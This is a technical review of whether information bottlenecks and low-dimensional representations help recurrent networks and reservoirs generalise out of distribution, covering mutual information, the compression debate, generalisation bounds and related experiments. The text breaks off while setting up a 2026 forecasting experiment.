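# Does an information bottleneck that forces low-dimensional representations improve out-of-distribution generalisation in recurrent networks?

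## Recurrent networks, dimension and the information bottleneck

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory, from each step to the next. Engineers use RNNs to forecast time series, and neuroscientists use them as simplified models of brain circuits. In both fields, a network is of limited use if it performs well only on inputs that resemble its training data. Good performance on inputs from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. One popular idea is that an information bottleneck, which compresses the input into a representation with few dimensions, improves OOD generalisation by keeping only the structure common to old and new conditions. The question is whether this works in recurrent networks.

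The evidence conflicts. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that their recurrent network needed a bottleneck to generalise out of distribution. Other researchers have built recurrent networks that extrapolate without one, or have found that performance in new conditions depends on the many weak dimensions a bottleneck would remove.

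### Recurrent networks and reservoirs

The hidden state of an RNN with N units is a vector h of N numbers, one per unit. At step t the network combines the new input xₜ with its previous state, and a readout turns the result into an output oₜ:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

oₜ = C hₜ

Here W is the N × N matrix of recurrent weights, U contains the input weights, b is a constant offset, and C is the readout, which maps the hidden state to the output and is usually linear, as here. The tanh function squashes each number to between −1 and 1. Because each hidden state depends on the previous one, the state can hold traces of inputs from many steps ago.

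Training an ordinary RNN means adjusting W, U, b and C together by gradient descent, which is slow because the error signal has to travel back through every time step. A reservoir avoids this. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, describe the usual recipe: draw W and U at random, rescale W so that its largest eigenvalue has a chosen size (which affects how long the network's memory lasts), and then never touch either matrix again. The state follows nearly the same equation as before,

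hₜ = (1 − λ) hₜ₋₁ + λ tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b),

where the leak rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the state changes. With λ = 1 this is the plain RNN above.

Only the readout C learns anything, and it does so by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, give the cost in a form that, for a single training sequence of T steps, amounts to

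(1/T) Σₜ ‖C hₜ − yₜ‖² + α‖C‖²,

where yₜ is the target. In forecasting, the target is simply the next input, xₜ₊₁. The minimum has a formula, so no gradual training is necessary: put the states side by side in a matrix H and the targets in a matrix Y, and the best readout is C = Y Hᵀ (H Hᵀ + αT·Id)⁻¹, with Id the identity matrix. A reservoir of 500 units (the size Rajpal and Goodman use) with ten outputs has 5,000 readout weights to fit, against up to 250,000 recurrent weights that stay as they were drawn.

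The penalty α also affects dimension, because it shrinks the readout's weight on each direction in the state space by a factor v/(v + α), where v is the mean squared activity along that direction. With α = 0.01, a strong direction with v = 1 keeps 99 per cent of its least-squares weight, and a weak one with v = 0.0001 keeps about 1 per cent. So even without a bottleneck, a reservoir's readout relies more on the strongest directions, though it can still use the weak ones if the data set is large enough and α is small enough.

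Once such a network has a readout, it can run in two modes. In open-loop mode it receives the true data at every step and predicts one step ahead. In closed-loop mode its last output becomes its next input, so it simulates the system it was trained on without further data, and small errors can accumulate. Some experiments also give the network a control input, a constant signal that indicates which variant of a task or system applies. Neuroscientists usually call this a tonic or contextual input. *Teaching Recurrent Neural Networks to Modify Chaotic Memories by Example* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2020) adds it as an extra term inside the nonlinearity, a fixed matrix times the control value.

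### Four things a bottleneck can limit

Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from vocabulary. "Low-dimensional" and "bottleneck" can refer to the width of a layer, the rank of the recurrent weights, the dimension of the activity, or the amount of information that passes through, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

A bottleneck that limits width is the easiest kind to picture. Rajpal and Goodman place a narrow linear layer of k units between the reservoir and the readout. The layer computes zₜ = V hₜ, where hₜ is the reservoir's activity and V is a matrix with k rows, so the readout receives only k weighted sums of that activity. The layer sends nothing back to the reservoir, so the reservoir's dynamics don't change.

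Limiting the rank of W, the number of independent directions in the matrix, constrains the network's dynamics. A rank-one matrix is the product of two vectors, W = m nᵀ. It takes one sum of the units' activity, weighted by n, and feeds it back to the units in the proportions m. Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023), in *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, build matrices of rank R from R such pairs and show that the network's state then stays within R + Nᵢₙ dimensions, where Nᵢₙ is the number of input signals. The state of a rank-two network with two inputs therefore spans at most four dimensions, however many units the network has. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) uses the term "low-rank bottleneck" for this kind of construction, in a 128-unit network whose recurrent matrices were factorised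 to ranks between 8 and 32.

The dimension of a network's activity is measured after the fact, and the result depends on the measure used. The common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the state varies most and ranks them by their share of the variance. One then counts how many components are needed to reach a chosen share of the total. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, mention 80 per cent as a common choice, while *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) uses 99 per cent. If a network's components hold 70, 15, 10, 4 and 1 per cent of the variance, the network is two-dimensional by the 80 per cent rule and four-dimensional by the 99 per cent rule. A third measure, the participation ratio, divides the squared sum of the variances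 by the sum of their squares, and gives about 1.9 for the same network.

Even this is incomplete, because PCA counts only the flat directions that the activity spans. Jazayeri and Ostojic call that number the embedding dimension and distinguish it from the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of variables needed to specify where the activity is on its surface. In their example, the activity lies on a ring, so one angle specifies its position and the intrinsic dimension is one. The embedding dimension is two if the ring is flat and can be three or more if it is twisted. Below, activity dimension means embedding dimension unless stated otherwise.

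Even in a simple network, the weight matrix W can have high rank while the activity has low dimension. For example, suppose a network has 100 units, no tanh, and W equal to half the identity matrix, so that each unit keeps half of its previous value and receives nothing from the others. W then has full rank, 100. Suppose also that the network receives two signals, each of which reaches all the units through its own fixed set of input weights. If the state starts at zero, every later state is a weighted sum of the two sets of input weights, so the activity has two dimensions.

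Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, calculated the activity of a linear network with rank-one weights under random input. The activity stays within a plane when all units receive the same noise, but spreads over all N dimensions when each unit receives independent noise, with equal variance in all but two of them. Low-rank weights therefore guarantee low-dimensional activity only if the inputs are also low-dimensional.

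Trained networks can also combine low-dimensional activity with high-rank weights. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained RNNs to find a reward on a track by adding up their speed over time. The dominant activity was low-dimensional, a loop that mapped onto positions along the track, yet the recurrent weights had full rank. The two strongest of the weights' independent directions were on average 5.2 times as strong as the mean of the rest. Low-dimensional activity also doesn't prove that learning has added structure. According to *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026), randomly connected networks produce activity of about the same dimension as brain recordings do, after accounting for limits such as finite recording time. This is relevant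 to reservoirs, whose recurrent weights are random by design.

### Mutual information

Limits on information need a definition first. The mutual information between two variables X and Z is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [ p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, and the logarithm to base 2 gives the answer in bits. If X is a fair coin toss and Z is a faithful record of it, then I(X;Z) = 1 bit. If Z is a separate coin toss, the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1 and the mutual information is zero.

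For continuous variables the sum becomes an integral, which is generally hard to estimate from data. Rajpal and Goodman simplify the problem by treating the variables as jointly Gaussian, so that the mutual information depends only on their covariances. For two scalar variables with correlation ρ, this gives −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, which is about 1.2 bits at a correlation of 0.9, 2.8 bits at 0.99 and 4.5 bits at 0.999. The Gaussian approximation captures only linear dependence. If x is symmetric around zero and y = x², the correlation is zero and the formula gives zero bits, although x determines y completely.

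As the correlation approaches 1, the formula's value grows without limit, and this is not specific to Gaussians. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the mutual information between a continuous input and the continuous output of a deterministic network is infinite. Intuitively, a real number has infinitely many digits, so ten noiseless real numbers can carry unlimited information. In principle so can one, since it can hold the interleaved digits of ten others. A narrow linear layer cannot interleave digits, and a ten-unit layer on a 500-unit reservoir loses whatever lies in the other 490 directions. But the mutual information between input and layer is infinite both before and after the loss, so measuring it does not reveal the loss.

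Computers round numbers, which makes the information finite but still large. *GILBO* (2018) puts the capacity of one 32-bit number between −1 and 1 at 26 bits, or about 260 bits for ten of them. Noise sets a tighter limit. In *On Predictive Information in RNNs* (2019), Dong, Oktay and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the hidden state before the readout. Because tanh bounds each unit's value, the size of the noise caps how much information the noisy state can carry about the past. For example, a unit with a Gaussian signal conveys about 6.6 bits when the noise is one hundredth as large as the signal, and half a bit when the noise is as large as the signal. A layer of ten such independent units would therefore carry 66 bits in the first case and 5 in the second, although its width is the same.

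### The information bottleneck objective

The information bottleneck (IB) in the strict sense is a principle for choosing a representation. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed it to make precise what counts as relevant information in a signal. Their speech example is a good one: a transcript of a recording needs far fewer bits than the sound, and if the words are what matters, it loses nothing. Let X be the input, Y the target (the words) and Z the representation, which one computes from X alone. The best Z minimises

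I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

The first term penalises information that Z retains about the input, the second rewards information that it retains about the target, and β sets the weight of the second relative to the first. At β = 0 only the penalty remains, so the best Z maps every input to the same point. As β grows without limit, the best Z becomes arbitrarily detailed. For an RNN, Dong and colleagues use the past of the sequence as X and its future as Y.

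In a simple example, the input is two independent fair bits and the target equals the first, so the second is irrelevant. The table gives the objective for each choice of what Z keeps; lower is better.

| Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective | β = ½ | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 2 − β | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The relevant bit only | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
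| The irrelevant bit only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2 the optimal representation keeps only the relevant bit, as desired, and at β = ½ it keeps nothing. At β = 1 these two representations tie, and *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that this happens whenever the input fully determines a discrete target. A noisy representation that passes on the relevant bit some of the time and a constant otherwise ties as well.

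The tie reflects a more general fact. A representation computed from X can't carry more information about Y than about X, so at β = 1 the objective never drops below zero, which is the score of an empty representation. Keeping information can improve on that score only if β is above 1. Rajpal and Goodman set β = 1, but they use the objective to monitor training. Their bottleneck layer learns to minimise the squared error of its predictions.

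The information bottleneck objective does not include the number of units. A single unit with four distinct levels can carry two bits, which is more than the one bit carried by a hundred units that all copy the relevant bit.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Test data are out of distribution when the joint distribution of inputs and targets differs from the one in training. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) singles out covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Contextures* (2025) distinguishes shifts by whether the new inputs were possible under the training distribution. If they were, the shift only changes how often each case occurs; otherwise, the network has to extrapolate, which is generally harder. As *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out,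 the label "OOD" doesn't specify the kind of shift, so it helps to check what changed in each experiment.

Five kinds of shift occur in the main experiments on recurrent networks:

| Shift | In training | At test | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values beyond the training range | Four strengths of a cue that sets how long an interval to produce | Cues outside that range | Beiran and colleagues |
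| Transformed inputs | Three-dimensional trajectories, randomly rotated into ten dimensions | The same systems under new rotations | Rajpal and Goodman |
| Entirely new systems | The Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B equations | The Chen, Sprott A and Lissajous equations | Rajpal and Goodman |
| Unvisited regions of the same system | Trajectories that settle at one of two resting points | Starting points that lead to the other | Norton and colleagues |
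| Changed input statistics | One distribution of movement speeds | Other distributions of speeds | Hawes and Nolan |

The categories can overlap. Kim and colleagues train a reservoir on copies of one chaotic trajectory, each shifted a little further along an axis and paired with a control value from 0 to 3, and then raise the control value to 40. That value is far outside the training range, and the correct output is a transformed version of a familiar trajectory.

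The shifts also differ in what they require of the network's memory. When only the speeds change, the rule for updating position stays the same, and the network has to apply it accurately to unfamiliar numbers. Under a new rotation or a new system, the correct next value for the same ten input numbers can differ from the one in training. No function of the current input alone can be right in both cases, so the network has to use the recent history of the sequence to infer how the trajectory moves.

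### Invariant and equivariant representations

A representation is invariant to a rotation if rotating the input leaves it unchanged, and equivariant if it changes in a matching way. Suppose a point travels around a circle of radius 5, passing through (3, 4) and then (0, 5). Rotating the whole trajectory a quarter turn anticlockwise moves these points to (−4, 3) and (−5, 0). A representation that records only the distance from the centre is invariant, because that distance is still 5. A representation that records the coordinates is equivariant, because it makes the same quarter turn as the input. In general, if g is the transformation and Φ the map from input to representation, invariance means Φ(g·x) = Φ(x) and equivariance means Φ(g·x) = g·Φ(x).

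*Flow Equivariant Recurrent Neural Networks* (Keller, 2025) shows that a recurrent network is not automatically equivariant to motion, even when its recurrent and input weights are both equivariant to shifts in space. If a whole input sequence is shifted by a fixed amount, the hidden state shifts with it. If the input instead moves steadily during the sequence, the hidden state is no longer a shifted copy of the one a stationary input produces. Keller's counterexample is a network that only adds each new input to its state. A stationary bump of input builds up into one tall bump, while a moving bump leaves a trail of small ones, and no shift turns the tall bump into the trail.

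Invariance alone isn't enough for forecasting. In the circle example, the correct prediction from the first point is (0, 5) on the original trajectory and (−5, 0) on the rotated one, so the output has to be equivariant. If the hidden state held only the distance from the centre, a fixed readout would give the same prediction for both trajectories and be wrong about at least one, so part of the state also has to hold the orientation.

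## The theoretical case that discarding information helps generalisation

The information bottleneck objective defines a good representation, but it doesn't show why such a representation would help with new data. Tishby and colleagues assumed the joint distribution of inputs and targets was known, and set aside the problem of learning it from a limited sample. The idea that compression helps a learner came later and starts from a counting argument.

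### Fewer cases to learn

A compressed representation Z of an input X treats some inputs as the same. If Z keeps I(X;Z) bits of information about X, it distinguishes roughly 2^I(X;Z) cases, and each bit it drops halves that number. A learner given only Z has to learn one answer per case instead of one per input.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) built a task that shows how discarding information can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The input is one of 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits. The digits represent points on a sphere, and the probability of each label depends only on properties that rotating the sphere doesn't change. The patterns therefore fall into 64 groups, and every pattern in a group has the same label probabilities. A representation that records only the group carries at most 6 bits instead of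 12. A learner with this representation needs examples from only 64 groups, and each example gives it some information about every other pattern in the same group.

### The claim that networks fit first and compress later

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main claim was that ordinary training finds such groupings by itself. They trained 50 small feedforward networks (networks without recurrence) on this task, each with different starting weights and with tanh layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. To estimate information, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin its output fell into for each of the 4,096 patterns.

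The networks trained on 85 per cent of the patterns went through two phases. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the following thousands of passes, they lost information about the input, while their information about the label mostly kept rising. The final layers ended up close to the theoretical optimum of the bottleneck objective.

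The proposed cause was noise in stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the error gradient from small batches of examples. After about 350 passes through the training data, the fluctuations between batches were larger than the average gradient. From then on the weights changed almost at random, limited only by the need to keep the training error low. On this account, these random changes erase every detail of the input that isn't needed to keep that error low, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting.

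In their experiments, compression did harm when the networks were trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns (about 205), because it also removed much of the information about the label. A small sample gives a poor estimate of which information is relevant. This matters for OOD generalisation because even a very large training set can't show that a feature is relevant if the feature affects the correct output only in conditions the set doesn't include.

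### What the measurements recorded

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) tested the claims about the two phases, the link to generalisation and the role of noise, and concluded that none holds in general. The compression phase depended mainly on the activation function. As a tanh unit's weights grow, its outputs cluster near −1 and 1. With 30 bins, the estimated information can fall from 4.9 bits, when the outputs are spread evenly, to at most 1 bit, when they fill only the two end bins. Rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, have no upper limit, and networks built from them showed no compression phase.

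Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the compression phase with the gradient computed from all the data at once. This removes batch noise, so it can't be the cause of the compression. To examine the link to generalisation, they used deep linear networks. As *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, both the generalisation error and the mutual information can be calculated exactly in these networks at every stage of training. The networks generalised without compressing.

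Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, examined what the binned estimate measures. For continuous inputs, the true mutual information between input and hidden layer is infinite, as noted earlier. For 4,096 separate patterns it is constant at 12 bits, because tanh is strictly increasing and so practically any choice of weights gives each pattern its own hidden state. Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed that the curves flatten towards this value as the bins shrink. The rise and fall in the earlier plots therefore reflected how closely the hidden states clustered, at a scale set by the bin width.

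To get a measure of information that can change during training, they added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit. The noise had almost no effect on performance. A network for recognising handwritten digits made 50 errors on average with or without noise of size 0.05. Their smallest example is a single tanh unit that receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to separate the 3 from the rest. If the four inputs are equally likely and the unit's outputs are far enough apart to stand out from the noise, the output carries 2 bits. Further training compresses the representation by merging the outputs for −3, −1 and 1, which share a label, near −1. The output then only distinguishes 3 from the other inputs, and carries 0.81 bits.

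In the noisy version of the original 12-input network, more compression did not bring better generalisation. The tanh network compressed in its later layers and reached 97 per cent accuracy on test data, but its test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes. A second version had a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevented saturation. It hardly compressed, yet it reached 98 per cent and its test loss didn't rise.

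Defenders of the theory have a partial answer. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adapted the estimation method to each network's range of activity and found compression in networks without saturating units too. A penalty on large weights increased compression and reduced overfitting. But the amount of compression varied widely with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated positively with generalisation. However, *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image-recognition networks, even with tanh units. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, calls the results on compression inconsistent.

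A weaker version of the idea still has support: training can discard irrelevant detail even when the total information about the input does not fall. When Saxe and colleagues mixed task-relevant with irrelevant inputs, the hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part, although the total information about the input could keep rising. This compression happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a later phase.

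Little of this applies to a reservoir, because its recurrent weights never change and training can't compress its state. Any compression has to happen in a trained layer after the reservoir, and the IB loss that Rajpal and Goodman compute there is also an estimate for a deterministic network.

### Adding noise to make the limit real

If the amount of information in a deterministic layer is infinite or constant, one remedy is to make the layer noisy on purpose and penalise what gets through. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, turned this into a practical training method. For each input x, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every unit of the bottleneck layer, and then draws the unit's value at random from that Gaussian distribution. The rest of the network has to predict the target from the random draw. Training minimises

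prediction error + β × KL[p(z|x), r(z)],

averaged over the data. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution for this particular input lies from a fixed reference r, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average is never smaller than I(X;Z), so pushing it down also limits the information. Here β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means a tighter bottleneck, the reverse of its role in the previous section.

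For one unit the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input has zero penalty and transmits no information. A unit with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1 for some input has a penalty of 6.3 nats, or 9.1 bits, for that input. Each distinction the network makes between inputs therefore adds to the penalty, and is worth making only if it reduces the prediction error by more than that amount.

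Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With 256 bottleneck units, the error on test images was 1.13 per cent, against 1.38 per cent for an ordinary network. The gain is modest, about 25 images in 10,000, and a competing method that penalises overconfident predictions had reached 1.17 per cent. Results were best when the bottleneck layer carried roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image. The error rose sharply once the layer carried less than 3.3 bits, the minimum for telling ten digits apart.

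The experiment also distinguished limiting information from reducing width. A two-unit bottleneck performed worse than a 256-unit one and had a larger gap between training and test performance. As β approached zero, training shrank the noise until the layer was nearly deterministic, and overfitting returned. In this case the benefit came from limiting the information in a wide layer, and narrowing the layer did not reproduce it.

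### Bounds on the generalisation gap

Theorists have tried to turn the counting argument into a guarantee. The quantity of interest is the generalisation gap, the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the n training examples. Schwartz-Ziv and others conjectured in 2019 that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n].

The exponential comes from the number of cases that Z distinguishes. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a representation that carries 10 bits gives a bound of about 0.23. At 20 bits the bound is about 7.2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

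Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, proved a version of this for compressed representations that don't depend on the training data. The number of examples that suffices grows exponentially with the entropy of the representation, so lower entropy helps. But it also grows exponentially with 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. They showed that this exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable. For an entropy of only 2 bits and an error of 0.01, some distributions require 2¹⁰⁰ examples. Low entropy still allows a long tail of rare inputs, and a learner has to see those too to reach a very small error.

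Their more damaging objection concerns encoders that learn from the same data. Suppose that half the examples have label 0 and half have label 1, and the encoder maps every training input to its own label. The representation then holds 1 bit, the minimum needed to determine the label on the training set, so it is an optimal solution of the bottleneck objective on those data. But the encoder is a lookup table, and its output on a new input can be anything. A penalty on I(X;Z) does not prevent this, because the memorising happens in the encoder, not in the representation.

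Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that takes account of this. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

gap ≲ √[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n],

where φ is the encoder and S the training set. The first term, I(X;Z|Y), is the information that Z holds about the input beyond what it holds about the target, and equals I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y). In the two-bit example of the previous section, it is 1 bit when Z keeps both bits and zero when Z keeps only the relevant one. The older quantity I(X;Z) can't reach zero without losing the target. The second term, I(φ;S), measures how much the encoder depends on the particular training set. It is large for a lookup table, so the bound then promises little, as it should.

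The new bound also grows much more slowly. If the encoder is fixed in advance, raising a representation's superfluous information from 10 to 20 bits multiplies the bound by about 1.4. Under the old formula, the same increase in I(X;Z) multiplies the bound by about 32.

Kawaguchi and colleagues assume a finite number of possible inputs, as on a digital computer, and use binning to extend the result to cases where the information is infinite. This deals with part of Goldfeld's objection. Coarser bins lower the measured information but add an error term for the effect of binning on the network's output, so widening the bins doesn't always improve the bound.

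Their experiments support combining the terms. Across 540 image classifiers, the gap in loss had a correlation of 0.71 with the superfluous information, which rose to 0.85 when they added the encoder's dependence on the data. The advantage almost disappears with rank correlations, where information about the input, averaged over the layers, scored 0.85 on its own and the combined measure scored 0.86. They describe controlling the information bottleneck as one way to control generalisation error, "although it is not the only or necessary way".

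The encoder term in this bound is zero when the readout reads a reservoir directly, because the reservoir's random weights don't depend on the training data. However, the reservoir state may hold a lot of superfluous information. A trained bottleneck layer can reduce that information, but its encoder learns from the data, so the encoder term may rise as the superfluous information term falls. The proof also assumes independent examples, and successive steps of a single time series are not independent.

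More importantly, all of these bounds concern test data from the training distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between the loss on a sample and the expected loss under the distribution that produced the sample. If the test data come from a different distribution, the bounds don't apply, however small the information terms are. A classifier that tells cows from camels by the colour of the ground could have a one-bit representation and a tiny generalisation gap, and still fail on a cow in a desert.

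### A bottleneck against spurious features

Out-of-distribution generalisation therefore needs a separate argument for the bottleneck, which Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) give in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They assume that the training data come from several environments, such as photographs of animals taken in different places. Invariant features, such as an animal's shape, have the same relation to the label in every environment, while spurious features, such as the background colour, have a relation to the label that changes between environments.

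An earlier method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation on which the same readout is optimal in every training environment. This should exclude the background, since the best way to use it differs between environments. Ahuja and colleagues show that the method fails when the invariant features determine the label.

Their example has two binary features. The invariant feature x₁ is a fair coin toss, and the label equals x₁. The spurious feature x₂ usually agrees with x₁, but how often it does so differs between environments. A classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts label 1 if the score is at least half of w₁ + w₂. Any classifier with w₁ > |w₂| classifies all training examples correctly. The table compares three classifiers for an environment in which the features agree 90 per cent of the time. Its last column gives each classifier's prediction for a new input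 with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, whose correct label is 0.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Training error | Entropy of the score | Prediction for (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0 | 1.47 bits | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 (right) |
| 0 and 1 | 10 per cent | 1 bit | 1 (wrong) |

The invariance requirement can't distinguish the classifiers in the first two rows, because both are perfect in every training environment, and adding environments of the same kind doesn't help. The bottleneck can distinguish them because the score in the first row takes four values and carries information about x₂ that isn't needed to predict the label. Picking the accurate classifier with the lowest entropy therefore selects the second row.

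The choice matters only because x₂ takes a value it never had in training. If x₂ stays at 0 or 1, the first classifier remains correct even when the two features always disagree. Ahuja and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training is enough when the combinations of features at test time all lie within the range of the training data.

A bottleneck without the invariance requirement can also pick the wrong feature. Suppose the label records whether two fair coin tosses differ, with random errors in 25 per cent of cases, and a spurious feature matches the label in 90 per cent of training cases. The two tosses are the invariant features, but they take 2 bits and predict the label only 75 per cent of the time. The spurious feature takes 1 bit, so it is better on both compression and training accuracy. Only its changing reliability between environments distinguishes it from the invariant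 pair.

Ahuja and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on image classifiers. It penalises the variance of the representation, as a proxy for its entropy, but doesn't limit the number of units, which was 256 in one experiment. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on test data from new environments. Colour adds information about the label beyond that in the shape in the second coloured-digit set, but not in the first.

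| Data set | Ordinary training | With bottleneck | With invariance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape sufficient | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, shape insufficient | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita (animal photographs) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The bottleneck improved on ordinary training in all four, by 7 to 33 percentage points. This is the best evidence in this section that limiting information can help out of distribution, but it comes from feedforward classifiers, and the theorems behind it cover linear models. In classification, no algorithm can guarantee success, even with a bottleneck, if the invariant features can move outside the range seen in training.

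Forecasting also differs from classification because its target is a number, not a category. Ahuja and colleagues report that ordinary training succeeds in linear regression whenever the invariant features determine the target, so a bottleneck is unnecessary. In the two-feature example, if the network has to output the value of x₁ itself, the input (1, 0) forces w₁ = 1 and the input (0, 1) forces w₂ = 0. A classifier only has to put each input on the correct side of a threshold, so its weights are much less constrained. Forecasting a noiseless dynamical system with a recurrent network is closer to linear regression on invariant features than to classifying cows, though it is not the same problem.

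### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The most striking extrapolation with an explicit information limit comes from control tasks. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents with the noisy encoder and Kullback–Leibler penalty described above. A strong penalty at the start kept the agents from learning anything useful, so the researchers began without one and raised β gradually.

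In the CartPole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, for a maximum reward of 200. Lu and colleagues trained agents with and without the bottleneck on push forces from 7 to 13 and pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55. The agent without it did well in training but failed on unfamiliar pole lengths. The agent with it succeeded in almost all tests with forces from 1 to 40 and lengths from 0.1 to 1.7. At forces of 80 and 160 and lengths up to 6.8, it scored above 195 in all six combinations.

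The gains were smaller on harder tasks. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was trained at body densities from 750 to 1,000 and tested from 50 to 2,000. Both agents did worse outside the training range, but the bottleneck helped at most densities, especially low ones. For a humanoid robot with altered mass and joint damping, the average reward in unfamiliar conditions was about 30 per cent higher with a well-chosen β. In a maze task, agents learned three mazes and then trained in a fourth. They learned the fourth about twice as fast with the bottleneck, which is evidence of faster adaptation rather than extrapolation without further training.

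On CartPole, tightening the bottleneck by raising β at first increased the number of unfamiliar settings the agent could handle, then sharply reduced it once the encoder had lost information the agent needed. The best value came from evaluating agents at many values of β, so the method needs some way to identify the right amount of compression.

These agents were all feedforward, not recurrent, and computed each action from the current observation. The bottleneck was not narrow either, since the CartPole encoder had 32 units for an observation of four numbers. Only the noise and the penalty limited the information passing through it.

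The agent's lack of memory affects how far the result applies to recurrent networks. The CartPole observation consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and speed, and a single observation doesn't reveal the pole's length. An agent without memory can't identify a new pole and adjust to it, so it has to find a rule that works for many poles, such as pushing towards the side on which the pole is falling. A bottleneck may favour such a rule by removing fine distinctions that matter only for the training poles. Predicting the pole's exact motion would require memory, because the motion depends on the pole's length, which the network would have to work out from several steps and keep in its state. The forecasting tests on recurrent networks also require this kind of memory.

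## The 2026 reservoir experiment that found a bottleneck necessary

In Rajpal and Goodman's forecasting experiment of July 2026, a fixed reservoir supplies this memory, and a trained bottleneck layer determines how much of it reaches the readout. The motivation comes from neuroscience. The activity of many neurons recorded together often follows a few shared patterns, known as neural manifolds. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these patterns help the brain do anything or are only a convenient summary of what single neurons do. In an artificial network, researchers can add or remove a low-dimensional layer and compare the results.

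### Six systems in ten dimensions

All the data come from simulated systems whose state is three numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃). For training, Rajpal and Goodman used the Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B equations. All three are chaotic, meaning that two trajectories with almost the same starting point separate exponentially. For testing, they held out the Chen and Sprott A equations, which are also chaotic, and a Lissajous curve, which consists of three sine waves and repeats exactly.

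The network never receives the three numbers themselves. For each sequence, Rajpal and Goodman draw a random 10 × 3 matrix R, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and compute ten inputs:

y = R x + noise

The matrix preserves distances and angles, so the trajectory keeps its shape but lies in a randomly oriented three-dimensional subspace of a ten-dimensional space. Each sequence has its own R. The fourth input might mostly follow x₁ in one Lorenz sequence and mix all three coordinates in the next. Rajpal and Goodman call a new R a rotation, and the input contains no label for which rotation applies.

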